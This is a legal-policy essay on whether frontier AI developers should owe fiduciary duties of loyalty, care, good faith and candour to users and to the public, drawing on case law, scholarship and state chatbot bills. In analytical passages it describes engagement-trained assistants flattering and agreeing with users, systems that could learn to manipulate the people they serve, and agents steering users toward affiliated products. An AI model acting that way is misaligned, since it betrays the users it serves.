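# Fiduciary duties as a model for what frontier AI developers owe the public

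## What fiduciary duties are and why they are proposed for AI developers

A fiduciary is a person or organization that has discretionary power over someone else's interests and is legally required to use it for the benefit of that person, called the beneficiary. The standard example is a trustee, who holds legal title to property, such as a house or an investment fund, and must manage it for the people named in the trust. American law also treats company directors, business partners, agents, lawyers, doctors and money managers as fiduciaries, though *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) notes that the list varies by state.

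Some lawyers, legislators and AI companies want to extend fiduciary duties to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They disagree about whether a developer would owe the duty to its users or to everyone its systems affect. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states in its charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty that broad could bind anyone. A legislator who uses the word "fiduciary" may also bring in the several centuries of law attached to it.

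### The four duties

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, counts four duties and defines each with AI assistants in mind.

Loyalty requires the fiduciary to act in the beneficiary's interest and not to put her own interest, or a third party's, ahead of it. Lange's example is a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture that she personally profits from. She has broken the duty even if the venture does well, because the wrong is deciding under a conflict of interest.

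The duty of care requires competent and informed judgement. Boine gives the example of a lawyer who breaches this duty by handing a client's case to someone incompetent. Lange includes a duty to seek out relevant information, so a fiduciary who could have learned something relevant and did not is in breach even if her decision turns out to be right.

Good faith limits the purposes for which a fiduciary may use her power. Suppose a trustee may divide a fund among four grandchildren as she thinks best, and she gives one of them nothing because he stopped coming to her Christmas dinners. She acts in bad faith, even though she gained no money and knew all the facts, because nobody gave her the power for that purpose.

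Candour requires a fiduciary to tell beneficiaries what they need to know to protect their interests. A lawyer who misses a filing deadline has to tell the client, even though this may give the client a claim against the lawyer.

Not everyone recognises four separate fiduciary duties. Boine places good faith under loyalty, and disclosure under loyalty or care depending on the context. Lange accepts that other writers group the duties in much the same way, particularly in corporate law, and thinks the grouping makes little practical difference. It matters more when drafting a statute. If the text imposes "loyalty and care" and never mentions disclosure, a court will have to decide whether those duties include it.

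### Meinhard v. Salmon

American lawyers learn what loyalty requires from a dispute about a hotel lease. In 1902 Walter Salmon, a property operator, took a twenty-year lease on the Hotel Bristol in New York and agreed to spend $200,000 turning it into shops and offices. Morton Meinhard, a wool merchant, put up half the money in return for 40 per cent of the net profits for the first five years and 50 per cent after that. He also agreed to bear half of any losses. Salmon alone managed the building.

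In January 1922, with less than four months of the lease left, the landlord, Elbridge Gerry, offered Salmon a much larger one. It covered the Bristol site and the neighbouring lots for up to eighty years, with a new $3 million building and a rent of at least $350,000, up from $55,000. Salmon signed on 25 January through a company he controlled. Meinhard first heard of the deal in February, and sued.

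In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals gave Meinhard very nearly half of the new venture. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a trustee must meet a standard stricter than the morals of the market place, "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive" (a punctilio is a fine point of correct conduct). He thought Salmon had very likely acted in good faith. The court did not consider whether Meinhard could have won the new lease if he had known about it, because it was enough that he had lost the chance to try. It also held that Salmon's sole control of the building made his duty to tell Meinhard more obvious, since only disclosure could put the two men on an equal footing. The court assumed, though, that Salmon could have kept the opportunity for himself if Gerry had offered a building in some distant part of the city.

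The court imposed a constructive trust, which treats someone who has gained through disloyalty as the trustee of the gain, and did not require Meinhard to prove a loss. Salmon had to give up half the shares in the new venture, less one that he kept to stay in charge, and Meinhard had to take on his part of the burdens.

### Sole interest or managed conflict

Cardozo's language is stricter than his decision. He wrote of a loyalty "undivided and unselfish", but he left open the possibility that Salmon could have competed for the lease and kept it if he had first told Meinhard about the offer. Judge William Andrews, dissenting with two colleagues, distinguished two kinds of rule more carefully. For a trustee, an executor or a guardian, neither good faith nor the absence of injury makes any difference. In looser relationships, a court looks at the facts and requires only honesty and fair dealing.

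The two rules can lead to opposite results on the same facts. Suppose a trust owns a house worth $400,000 and the trustee buys it herself for $410,000. Under strict trust law, she must act in the beneficiary's sole interest. Unless the trust document, the beneficiary or a court gave her permission beforehand, the beneficiary can have a court undo the sale, even if the price was generous. Now suppose a company owns the house and one of its directors buys it at the same price. If she tells the board about her interest and the directors who have no stake approve, the sale will normally stand. Without that approval, she can still try to prove that the sale was fair to the company. Much of corporate law similarly allows conflicts of interest and regulates how people handle them.

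The strict rule makes sense because the trustee usually has all the information and a beneficiary can seldom find out whether the price was right, so forbidding the deal is safer than investigating it. That reasoning fits AI developers rather well. But applied literally, the rule would stop them from selling anything, since every subscription also benefits the seller. Trustees may take an agreed fee, but a shareholder's return differs because it grows with every decision that favors the shareholder.

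Lange's own proposal sits between the two. It allows a developer to run a profitable business, but loyalty requires the developer to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, to neutralise it if it cannot (by keeping the conflicted interest away from the decision), and to stop the activity if neither is possible. The last step is much stricter than anything required of directors. Managing a conflict also depends on someone without a stake who can give approval, such as an independent director or an informed client, and nobody obviously fills that role for the general public.

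### How the duty differs from contract and negligence

Parties to a contract owe each other only what they agreed, and either may drive a hard bargain or keep quiet about a better offer. Fiduciary duties go beyond the agreed terms. The court in *Meinhard* did not ask which clause of the joint venture agreement Salmon had broken. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking to act for someone even where the written terms disclaim it, which would matter to any company that relies on its terms of service. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, however, argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, the ones the parties would have written if they had bargained over the point. If they are right, it is hard to see what a non-user, meaning someone affected by an AI system who has no dealings with its developer, could claim.

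Negligence law protects strangers by imposing a duty not to injure people carelessly. A driver owes this duty to every pedestrian, but she need not put a pedestrian's interests before her own, and a pedestrian she narrowly misses has no claim. Boine retells an example from the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards about the retailer Target, which had worked out from its data which customers were pregnant. The customers disliked getting coupons that revealed this, so Target hid the baby coupons among others for wine glasses and lawnmower blades. Hartzog and Richards think this did not breach a duty of care but would clearly have breached a duty of loyalty if Target had owed one.

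The difference in timing may matter most for AI. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model can help an untrained person break into hospital computers, and the developer releases the model without disclosing this. Apart from any statute on the subject, a hospital that is not a customer has no contract to sue on, and it has no negligence claim until somebody breaks in and does damage. If the developer owed the hospital a duty of candour, it would breach that duty on the day of release.

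### Why the model appeals for AI

Developers have wide discretion. They choose the training data, the tests, which requests a model refuses and when to release it, and they can change any of these choices. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had gone from answering almost any question, even a dangerous one, to being much more cautious (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models that refuse less, would make the companies reconsider that caution.

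Lange points out that users have no access to a developer's training data, evaluation procedures or monitoring, and so cannot verify that a system works in their interest. Boine adds that people may not realise an AI system is influencing them. These conditions are close to the standard account of when fiduciary law applies. Boine quotes four elements from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel: the fiduciary offers a useful service that takes expertise, holds power or property that others have entrusted to it, puts them at risk by holding it, and is too costly for them to monitor.

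Fiduciary duties can also reach new practices sooner than legislation can. A legislature can ban a practice only once somebody has thought of it, whereas loyalty and care are open standards that a court can apply afterwards to whatever the developer did. Lange argues that discretion as broad as developers have calls for such standards. They are vague, though, and nobody can be sure what a new one requires until judges have decided some cases, which can take longer than passing a statute.

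These arguments only partly support treating AI developers as fiduciaries. Lange concedes that employers have discretion over matters central to their workers' welfare without being their fiduciaries. Chemical companies and aircraft makers also make decisions that outsiders cannot check, and the law deals with them mostly through licences, inspections and liability for accidents. Frankel's requirement that people entrust the power is the hardest to meet. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening has arguably entrusted something to the company behind it, but the hospital in the example has not entrusted anything to anyone.

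### What kind of companies they are

Any new duty would apply to companies whose directors already owe duties, and a company's legal form largely determines to whom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit, so a PBC's board could have considered whether Musk was the right person to run the forum.

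In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they build AI for humanity's benefit. Lévesque concludes that all three put financial interest first when the two conflict, whatever their legal form. If that is right, who controls the board matters at least as much as legal form, and the table gives both.

| Company | Legal form | Who has control | Shares |
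|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Conventional for-profit corporation | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | Publicly traded |
| Meta | Conventional for-profit corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Publicly traded |
| SpaceX (AI division, formerly xAI) | Conventional for-profit corporation | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of the votes before the public offering | Public offering in June 2026 |
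| OpenAI | PBC | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can replace every director | Private |
| Anthropic | PBC | A trust elects most of the board; the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Public offering in November 2026 |

Musk's share of the votes comes from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), which also reported that SpaceX had acquired xAI, his AI company. Anthropic's arrangements come from its filing to go public, which creates five classes of common stock and sells only one, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 per cent when the company reorganised in October 2025, so the Foundation's control rests on special rights rather than the size of its stake. OpenAI expects to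 be ready for a public offering in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), while OpenAI's company is a Delaware one, so a duty that depended on state corporate law could mean different things for the two.

### Five tests of a workable standard

The duty in *Meinhard* worked because of several conditions that may not hold for an AI developer. These conditions provide five tests for any proposed duty.

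1. There must be an identifiable beneficiary. Meinhard was one man with a signed agreement. "Registered users of this product" is a class whose members a court could list. "Humanity" includes people who want opposite things from the same decision.

2. The duty must give real guidance for a decision. Salmon needed only to tell Meinhard before he signed. A duty passes if two competent boards, reading the same words on the morning of a release, would both rule out some of the same options. If each could justify whatever it already meant to do, it fails.

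3. It must be compatible with the company's other duties. Salmon had no outside shareholders to answer to. The Twitter directors did, and a duty to the public that simply sits beside an unamended duty to stockholders will tend to give way, because the stockholders can sue.

4. Someone must be able to enforce it. Part of this is standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Latsonas explains that donors to a charity and its intended beneficiaries generally cannot go to court over how it uses its money, and that the job falls largely to state attorneys general. Standing is no use without information and a motive, however. Meinhard learned of the new lease within weeks and had a fortune at stake.

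5. The remedy must help. The New York court could divide a block of shares. No court can call back a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, once strangers have downloaded them, and a company may not have enough money to compensate everyone whom a serious accident harms. For the worst cases the useful remedies come before release, such as an order to disclose a test result or to wait, and only someone who learns of the danger in time can ask for one.

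## Deciding whether a developer is a fiduciary of its users

Users are the easiest case for a fiduciary duty, since they are identifiable and deal with the developer directly. It is less clear whether a developer already owes them this duty or a legislature would have to create it. That depends on how someone becomes a fiduciary.

### Fiduciaries by category and by fact

Trustees, lawyers and some others are fiduciaries because of the role they hold. A lawyer owes her client loyalty from the day she takes the case, and the client never has to prove that he trusted her. AI developers do not hold a role of this kind.

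Courts can also find a fiduciary relationship in the facts of a case. Suppose a retired accountant offers to look after his neighbour's savings, and after a few years she signs whatever he puts in front of her. He holds no office, but a court may well decide that he is her fiduciary. According to Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), judges consider whether the person cultivated a relationship of trust, claimed expertise, gave advice that the other person relied on and had her complete trust. Law professor Daniel Solove writes in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* that courts work from factors and have no fixed list, so a new kind of company can qualify.

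Lange thinks a developer's duty to users would have to arise from the facts of their relationship, since it fits no existing fiduciary category. The drawback is that a company may not find out that it owes the duty until it loses a lawsuit, whereas a lawyer knows on the first day.

### The test, step by step

Lange's account amounts to a test with four steps.

1. The company has discretionary control over interests central to the user's welfare. Lange names mental health, decision-making, time and attention, among others. A developer affects all of these when it sets an assistant's personality, decides how much it remembers, or chooses the point at which it steps in if a user seems unwell.

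2. The user is vulnerable to those choices. She can change her settings, keep some things to herself or leave, but none of this protects her from a decision that the company makes for reasons unrelated to her welfare.

3. The user comes to rely on the company. She shares information, builds up a history of conversations, customises the assistant and may grow attached to it, and each of these makes leaving more costly.

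4. The company has undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and the user reasonably relies on that undertaking.

Whether a developer is a fiduciary of its users depends mostly on whether it has undertaken to act for their benefit. Employers have similar power over their workers but are not fiduciaries, because they never undertake to run the business for the workers' benefit.

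A company's terms of service are unlikely to contain such an undertaking either. Lange argues that the company makes it through the product's design. A system built for advice, support or companionship expresses attentiveness and concern for the user in every conversation. The company also has more control over the relationship than a doctor or a teacher does, because it can change the terms on its own.

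Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, holds that companies acquire responsibilities to users when they design conversational agents to behave like human advisers. Erickson also answers the objection that an agent is only a tool, like a hammer, by saying that the duty would bind the company, not the software. A sceptic could still object that friendliness is not a promise, since a car salesman may ask after a customer's children without undertaking to put her interests before his commission. The better answer to this objection is probably that relying on the salesman is unreasonable, because everyone knows how he earns his living, whereas few users know what behaviour an assistant's training rewarded.

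### Three products

Lange uses three factors to judge how strong an undertaking is: what the company built the system for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long a relationship it is designed for. The table applies these factors and the four steps to three kinds of product.

| | One-off search tool | General assistant used for months | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The company ranks the results | The company sets behaviour, memory and updates | The company also sets the personality the user is attached to |
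| Vulnerability | Low, since the user can check other sources | High for personal advice, lower for a spreadsheet formula | High, particularly for isolated users |
| Reliance | Little, and it ends with the search | Grows with stored context and custom instructions | Often emotional, and the product invites it |
| Undertaking | To return relevant results | Disputed | Strong, since the product presents itself as caring about the user |
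| Fiduciary? | No | Yes for Lange, uncertain in court | Yes for Lange, and the likeliest of the three in court |

General assistants are the difficult case, and most frontier AI developers sell them. A woman might use one for eight months and tell it about her divorce, her salary and her back pain. Lange thinks this kind of ordinary use meets all three factors. The company could answer that it sold her a tool for writing and coding, and that she chose to confide in it. I expect courts to disagree about such cases, and the company's advertising and memory features would matter a good deal.

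Lange treats fiduciary status as binary. Once a product passes the threshold, the company owes all four duties, and the strength of the undertaking affects only how much each duty requires. A companion app would need closer monitoring and fuller disclosure than a productivity assistant. But the factors are matters of degree, so someone has to set the threshold. A legislature could base it on a feature that is easy to check, such as whether the product stores personal information between sessions.

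### What the four duties would require

Lange turns the duties into requirements for a company. Under the duty of loyalty, it would separate the teams responsible for engagement figures from the teams that decide how the model treats users. Independent reviewers would check the training and testing against users' interests, and the company would record its reasons for decisions that affect users so that a regulator could read them later.

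The most important part of the duty of care here is the duty to seek out information. A man prone to delusions may talk to a chatbot every night for weeks while it agrees with him a little more each time. He reads one exchange at a time and doesn't notice the drift, but the company has the whole record and could. A company that never looked would be in breach even if it could not have prevented the harm. A company that claims monitoring is too expensive would have to open its data and cost estimates to outside reviewers who are free to publish what they find. Lange concedes that this duty gives the company more power over users, because it has to observe them more closely. A company may legitimately know less because it designed its system to protect users' privacy, but it is in breach if it designed the system to avoid learning about harm. Only a record of its reasons would distinguish the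 two.

Candour applies at the start and whenever something important changes. A company should not let a companion express a commitment that the company will not keep, and it should announce material changes beforehand, explain them, and give users time to leave. Lange cites De Freitas and colleagues (2024), who studied the companion app Replika. Its active users rated their bond with the companion as closer than their bond with their closest human friend. After an undisclosed update changed the companion's behaviour, the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose roughly fivefold. Forum posts are a crude measure of distress, but the rise at least shows that users would have wanted to hear about the change.

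Lange argues that a developer can breach its duty of good faith even when it is trying to help its users. Suppose a developer makes its assistant disagree with people more often because it thinks this is good for them. It expects to lose engagement, and it announces and explains the change. Lange finds no breach of loyalty, care or candour, but does find a breach of good faith, because the users never authorised the company to reshape the assistant around its own idea of their welfare. The change also overrides instructions that some users had written. Companies may still make changes to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and third parties, as long as that is the real reason.

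This part of the theory seems too strict to me. On Lange's own account, an assistant's habit of flattering its users breaches loyalty and candour, and a company that corrects the habit is acting on a judgement about what is good for users. Lange would presumably allow the correction as a remedy for the breach, but a cautious legal department might well leave the flattery in place.

### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

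A company might train its assistant partly on whether users return the next day. When a man complains about his brother, the assistant could suggest calling the brother or agree that the brother is impossible. If 60 per cent of users return after the first kind of reply and 70 per cent after the second, training will push the assistant towards agreeing, even if nobody at the company intends it.

For Lange, a training signal that tracks whether users benefited creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect stand-in for users' interests, so relying on them is mainly a problem of care. It becomes a problem of loyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Training on metrics tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict of interest from the start.

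The company in the example must first try to eliminate the conflict by removing its own stake in return visits. It might change its prices so that it earns nothing more from heavier use, though almost any business still wants its customers back. If it cannot eliminate the conflict, it must neutralise it, which is the purpose of the separate teams and independent reviews.

Neutralising a conflict of interest is harder here than in finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can pay her a salary instead and leave the advice to her judgement. In a commercial assistant, the engagement metric is closely tied to the training target, and Lange says the two are hard to separate with current methods. A new reporting line between two teams doesn't remove the conflict if both use a model that learned from return visits.

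If neutralising fails, the conflicted activity must stop. Lange does not say how much that covers. It could mean that the company stops training on return visits but keeps selling the assistant, or that it withdraws the assistant altogether. A legislature adopting the rule would have to choose, and I think it would pass only the narrower version. Even then, some flattery would remain, because companies commonly train assistants on human ratings of their answers, and raters reward agreement whether or not the company earns anything from it.

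Lange's proposal is about how companies should organise themselves and does not describe a legal claim that a user could bring, so a lawyer would still have to find a basis for one.

### Who owes the duty, and whether courts can impose it

William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that courts can identify fiduciary relationships involving AI without new legislation, because they have long identified such relationships in new settings by examining the facts. They would look at how a company designs and markets the system, what the system says about itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. A chatbot that tells a user it is her therapist could therefore create a fiduciary duty through that statement.

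Marks places the duty on the deployer, the company that offers the system to users, which is often not the company that trained the model. If a start-up licenses a frontier model and sells it as a counsellor, the start-up is the fiduciary. A frontier developer would be bound when it deploys its own assistant, but perhaps not at all when its model reaches people through another company's product. Lange assigns the duties to whoever has the relevant control, so in the start-up example the developer would be responsible for the training, and the start-up for monitoring and revisions if it controls them. Lange's rule fits the technology better because the start-up cannot remove a bias that the developer trained in, but Marks's is easier for users to apply because they know whose app they downloaded.

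The duties are similar. Marks names loyalty, care and confidentiality, and would bar self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. The deployer of a doctor bot would owe only the duties that match what the bot in practice undertook to do, not everything a doctor owes, and it could not disclaim them in its standard terms. Marks also places products on a spectrum, from systems that companies deliberately market for roles fiduciaries have traditionally filled to systems that users treat as authorities although they were never presented that way. The woman with the general assistant would be somewhere in the middle.

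Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a more cautious proposal in August 2026. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, are concerned with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or moving money with little human involvement. They would bind both developers and deployers, with four obligations:

- disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent;
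- do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests;
- use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use;
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

An agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones would break the rule on steering. The duty would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only within the task the user gave it. The brief takes this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the American pensions law, under which a firm is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The brief recommends starting with health care and finance, where fiduciary duties to patients and clients already exist.

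The brief expresses doubt that courts would impose any of this on their own. Agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, requires the person being represented to directly control the agent's actions. Users do not control AI companies, so developers do not fall into the existing category of agents. They could still be fiduciaries under Marks's approach, which depends on the facts of each relationship. But Marks acknowledges that the earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries never took hold in law, and LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, written during the debate over that proposal, reported that no court had yet recognised a platform as a fiduciary.

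Courts can also act only if someone sues, and the Stanford brief notes that users cannot see when an agent has steered them and usually lose little when it does. Marks may be right about what courts could do, but a legislator who wants users to have this protection soon should not wait for a ruling.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

These proposals build on an idea that Jack Balkin of Yale Law School did most to popularise. Solove traces it further back, to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr in 2001 and to his own 2004 book. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) noted that the First Amendment often protects a stranger who publishes somebody's secrets, yet a patient can sue a doctor who does the same, because of their relationship. He proposed that online companies that hold sensitive information about users, and depend on their trust, should not be allowed to use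 that information against them either.

The duty would vary with the service, so Google would not have to be treated like a psychotherapist. A company's size would not matter, and offering a search function would not by itself make it a fiduciary. Because these distinctions are hard to make, Balkin also took up the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's suggestion that companies might volunteer to be fiduciaries in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

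*Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes Balkin's definition, in which an information fiduciary's special duties concern the information it obtains through the relationship. This is too narrow for AI, because an assistant can flatter a man into quarrelling with his brother without disclosing or misusing any facts about him. Lange and Marks also cover how the system behaves.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

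The best-known criticism is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. They agreed that online platforms needed regulating but thought making them fiduciaries was the wrong way to do it.

Khan and Pozen's main objection is that directors already owe duties to shareholders. In *Symposium*, a blog post introducing their article, they argued that what is good for Facebook's users, for example, will often be bad for its shareholders, so a second set of duties would divide the directors' loyalties. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), replied that they had confused the company with its directors. The company would owe the duty to users, and the directors would still owe theirs to shareholders while keeping the company within the law. Financial companies routinely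 work this way. BlackRock managed $8.68 trillion for its customers in December 2020, often as their fiduciary, while its directors owed duties to its shareholders.

I find Tuch's reply convincing for a duty that a statute or court imposes. It does not help with a voluntary promise that a company can withdraw, because directors who break such a promise may not be breaking any law.

Khan and Pozen also thought platforms were unlike professionals. Doctors and lawyers exercise expert judgement for each client and need private information to do it, whereas Facebook provides access to a communications network and collects personal data in return. Surveys suggested that more than two thirds of its users did not know that it classified their interests. The critics have largely won the argument about platforms, since Marks accepts that platforms lacked the defined purpose, delegation and trust that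 fiduciary law requires. AI assistants differ from platforms because they give individual answers to individual questions, and a medical or financial answer is often better if the user discloses more.

Supporters of the theory have done less to answer the charge that it is vague. Khan and Pozen found "tensions and ambiguities" in it, and Tuch accepted that supporters need to be more specific about how wide and how strict the duties would be. Loyalty, for example, may mean following the user's instructions or serving her best interests. A user who asks for the best vape would get a recommendation under the first reading and possibly a lecture under the second. Erickson's fiduciary agent would still give the information and might add a warning, which seems sensible, but companies could defend other answers.

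Khan and Pozen's last objection is that a company funded by advertising has little reason to put users first. They feared that a fiduciary label would breed "an enervating complacency" about the structural power of platforms. Tuch replied that if a strict duty would force companies to change how they make money, critics who want that change should welcome it. This reply works only for a strict duty. Lange's rule that a conflicted activity must cease would threaten a business built on engagement, while a duty merely to disclose conflicts would leave that business intact and make it look respectable. Whether legislators would then lose interest in stronger measures is a political question that legal argument can't settle.

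### Bills and laws

Legislators have tried to apply this idea to data since 2018, when more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Senator Hassan, Colleagues Reintroduce Legislation to Protect People's Personal Data Online* says the bill's duty of loyalty would bar companies from using identifying data in ways that harm users. That duty would not require a company to act in users' best interest, and it covers data but not conduct.

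The latest version of the Data Care Act came in December 2025 with 13 sponsors, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570*. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and companies could not contract out of it, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Data Care Act of 2025*. Benthall and Shekman list other bills with similar duties from 2021 and 2022, in Congress, Massachusetts and New York, but none became law.

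The European Union has gone further in one narrow field. Its Data Governance Act of 2022 requires data intermediaries, companies that help people manage who uses their data, to act in those people's best interests and to use the data only for that service. Like the older professional categories, data intermediaries have a defined role with duties attached to it.

Legislators have been much more active on chatbots than on duties of loyalty. Student Privacy Compass (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in the states in 2026, and Nebraska was the fourth state to enact one that year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The table lists some of these bills alongside the loyalty proposals.

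| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act of 2025 (US Senate) | Duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality for user data | In the Senate Commerce Committee, with no further action by February 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act (Senator Mark Warner) | Agents may not benefit their provider to the user's detriment; providers register with the FTC | Discussion draft as of August 2026 |
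| California SB 243 | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human, crisis protocols, protections for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Similar disclosures, and a ban on manipulative engagement tactics aimed at minors | Signed 24 March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Companion chatbot rules that users can enforce in court, with statutory damages | Awaiting signature in spring 2026 |
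| California AB 2023 and SB 1119 | Children's safety in companion chatbots | Each had passed one chamber by August 2026 |

The Stanford brief describes Warner's draft, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the California law in force. *Washington Gov. Ferguson Signs HB 2225 Requiring AI Companion Chatbot Disclosures* (2026) gives the details for Washington, and IAPP's *A view from DC* covers the right to sue in Washington and Oregon. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows the two pending California bills.

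States have mostly enacted specific rules rather than a general duty of loyalty, which remains a proposal. Washington's ban comes closest to such a duty because it forbids companies to pursue engagement by certain means, such as encouraging a child to keep secrets from her parents. Nobody has to prove a relationship of trust to enforce such a rule. But the ban protects only minors, and a company can obey it while using every adult's return visits as a training signal.

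### Designing and auditing a loyal system

A company that accepts the duty still has to turn "act in the user's interest" into something engineers can build and auditors can check. Benthall and Shekman offer a six-step procedure for this. A bank could apply it, for example, to a budgeting assistant for couples who share an account.

1. Context. The designers write down the purpose of the service, the roles people have in it and the rules that already apply. Here that means household finance, so banking and consumer law come in.

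2. Identification. They decide who the principals are and whether some take priority. Both partners are principals. The bank employees who operate the system are not, although they may have their own interface.

3. Assessment. They work out what the principals' interests are, from spending habits, stated preferences, measures of well-being or a legal standard. Each source has faults, since a gambler's spending does not reveal his best interests and people's stated preferences change with the wording.

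4. Aggregation. They decide what happens when interests conflict, say because one partner wants to clear a debt and the other wants a holiday. Trust law supplies a duty of impartiality, under which the outcome can be unequal as long as favouritism and the bank's own interest play no part.

5. Loyalty. They check that nothing in the design conflicts with those interests, and then add specific rules, such as collecting no more data than the service needs.

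6. Care. They ask how prudent a system in this field should be and test it to that standard.

A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite limits the aggregation step. Any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings either lets one person dictate the result, allows only two possible outcomes, or can reward people for misreporting what they want. A partner who learns how the assistant weighs requests might exaggerate what they want. Benthall and Shekman suggest working out people's interests separately from combining them. They also suggest not letting the system keep learning those interests while it runs, because it could learn to manipulate the people it is learning from.

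Assessment also involves choosing how much the future should count. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is V = r + βV′, where r is the benefit now, V′ is the value of what follows, and β is the weight on the future, between 0 and 1. Suppose a new phone on credit is worth 3 to a customer today and costs 4 later. With β at 0.5, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and the assistant recommends the phone. With β at 0.9, it is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the assistant advises against it. A customer's past spending may suggest the lower β. Benthall and Shekman think a loyal system might use a higher one, much as an investment adviser nudges clients to think long-term. Making that change later without asking would conflict with Lange's duty of good faith, so the bank should tell the couple at the start.

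Benthall and Shekman illustrate the duty of care with an imaginary social media company, Zmeta, whose users sue because its service is addictive. Zmeta's lawyers argue that engagement showed what users wanted. A court could apply a "prudent user rule", drawn from research on addiction and well-being, and hold that Zmeta was negligent to treat engagement as a measure of users' interests. The rule may be the most usable idea in the paper, because it replaces a general argument about loyalty with a standard that expert witnesses can address.

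The procedure was proposed as at best necessary for compliance, never sufficient. It was also written before agents could act for users at any scale. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and in great numbers. Behavioural tests may help, and *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) offers a framework and a dataset for testing the loyalty of agents. A test can catch an agent that books the wrong hotel, but it would be less good at showing why the agent did so, which is what matters for loyalty.

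### What a duty to users leaves out

Even a well-drafted duty to users would not address every concern about frontier AI. Lange sets aside open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, because the developer no longer controls what happens to them. Conflicts between users are also unresolved. Benthall and Shekman can tell a bank to be impartial between two partners, but a general assistant may have hundreds of millions of users with opposed interests, including some who are suing each other. A duty to users also leaves market power unaddressed, and The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* calls fiduciary standards for agents a necessary start that probably needs to be paired with antitrust enforcement.

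The largest gap concerns non-users. In the earlier example, the hospital has no account with the developer, and the user is the intruder whom the model can help break into the hospital's computers. Lange would allow the developer to restrict the model to protect third parties, but that permission does not oblige it to do so, and the hospital could not complain if the developer did nothing. More loyalty to users could make things worse for outsiders, since an agent that pursues its user's interests single-mindedly will bargain harder, and perhaps deceive more readily, on her behalf.

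## Owing the duty to people who are not users

OpenAI has promised a duty wide enough to cover the hospital. It wrote in its Charter, a short statement of principles, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Google DeepMind and Anthropic also claim to work for humanity, but of the statements Lévesque quotes, only OpenAI's contains the word "fiduciary".

### What the Charter promises

According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role*, the Charter dates from 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit research lab without shareholders. The sentence on fiduciary duty appears under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits". It follows a commitment to use any influence OpenAI gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI then predicts that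 it will need substantial resources, and promises to work diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

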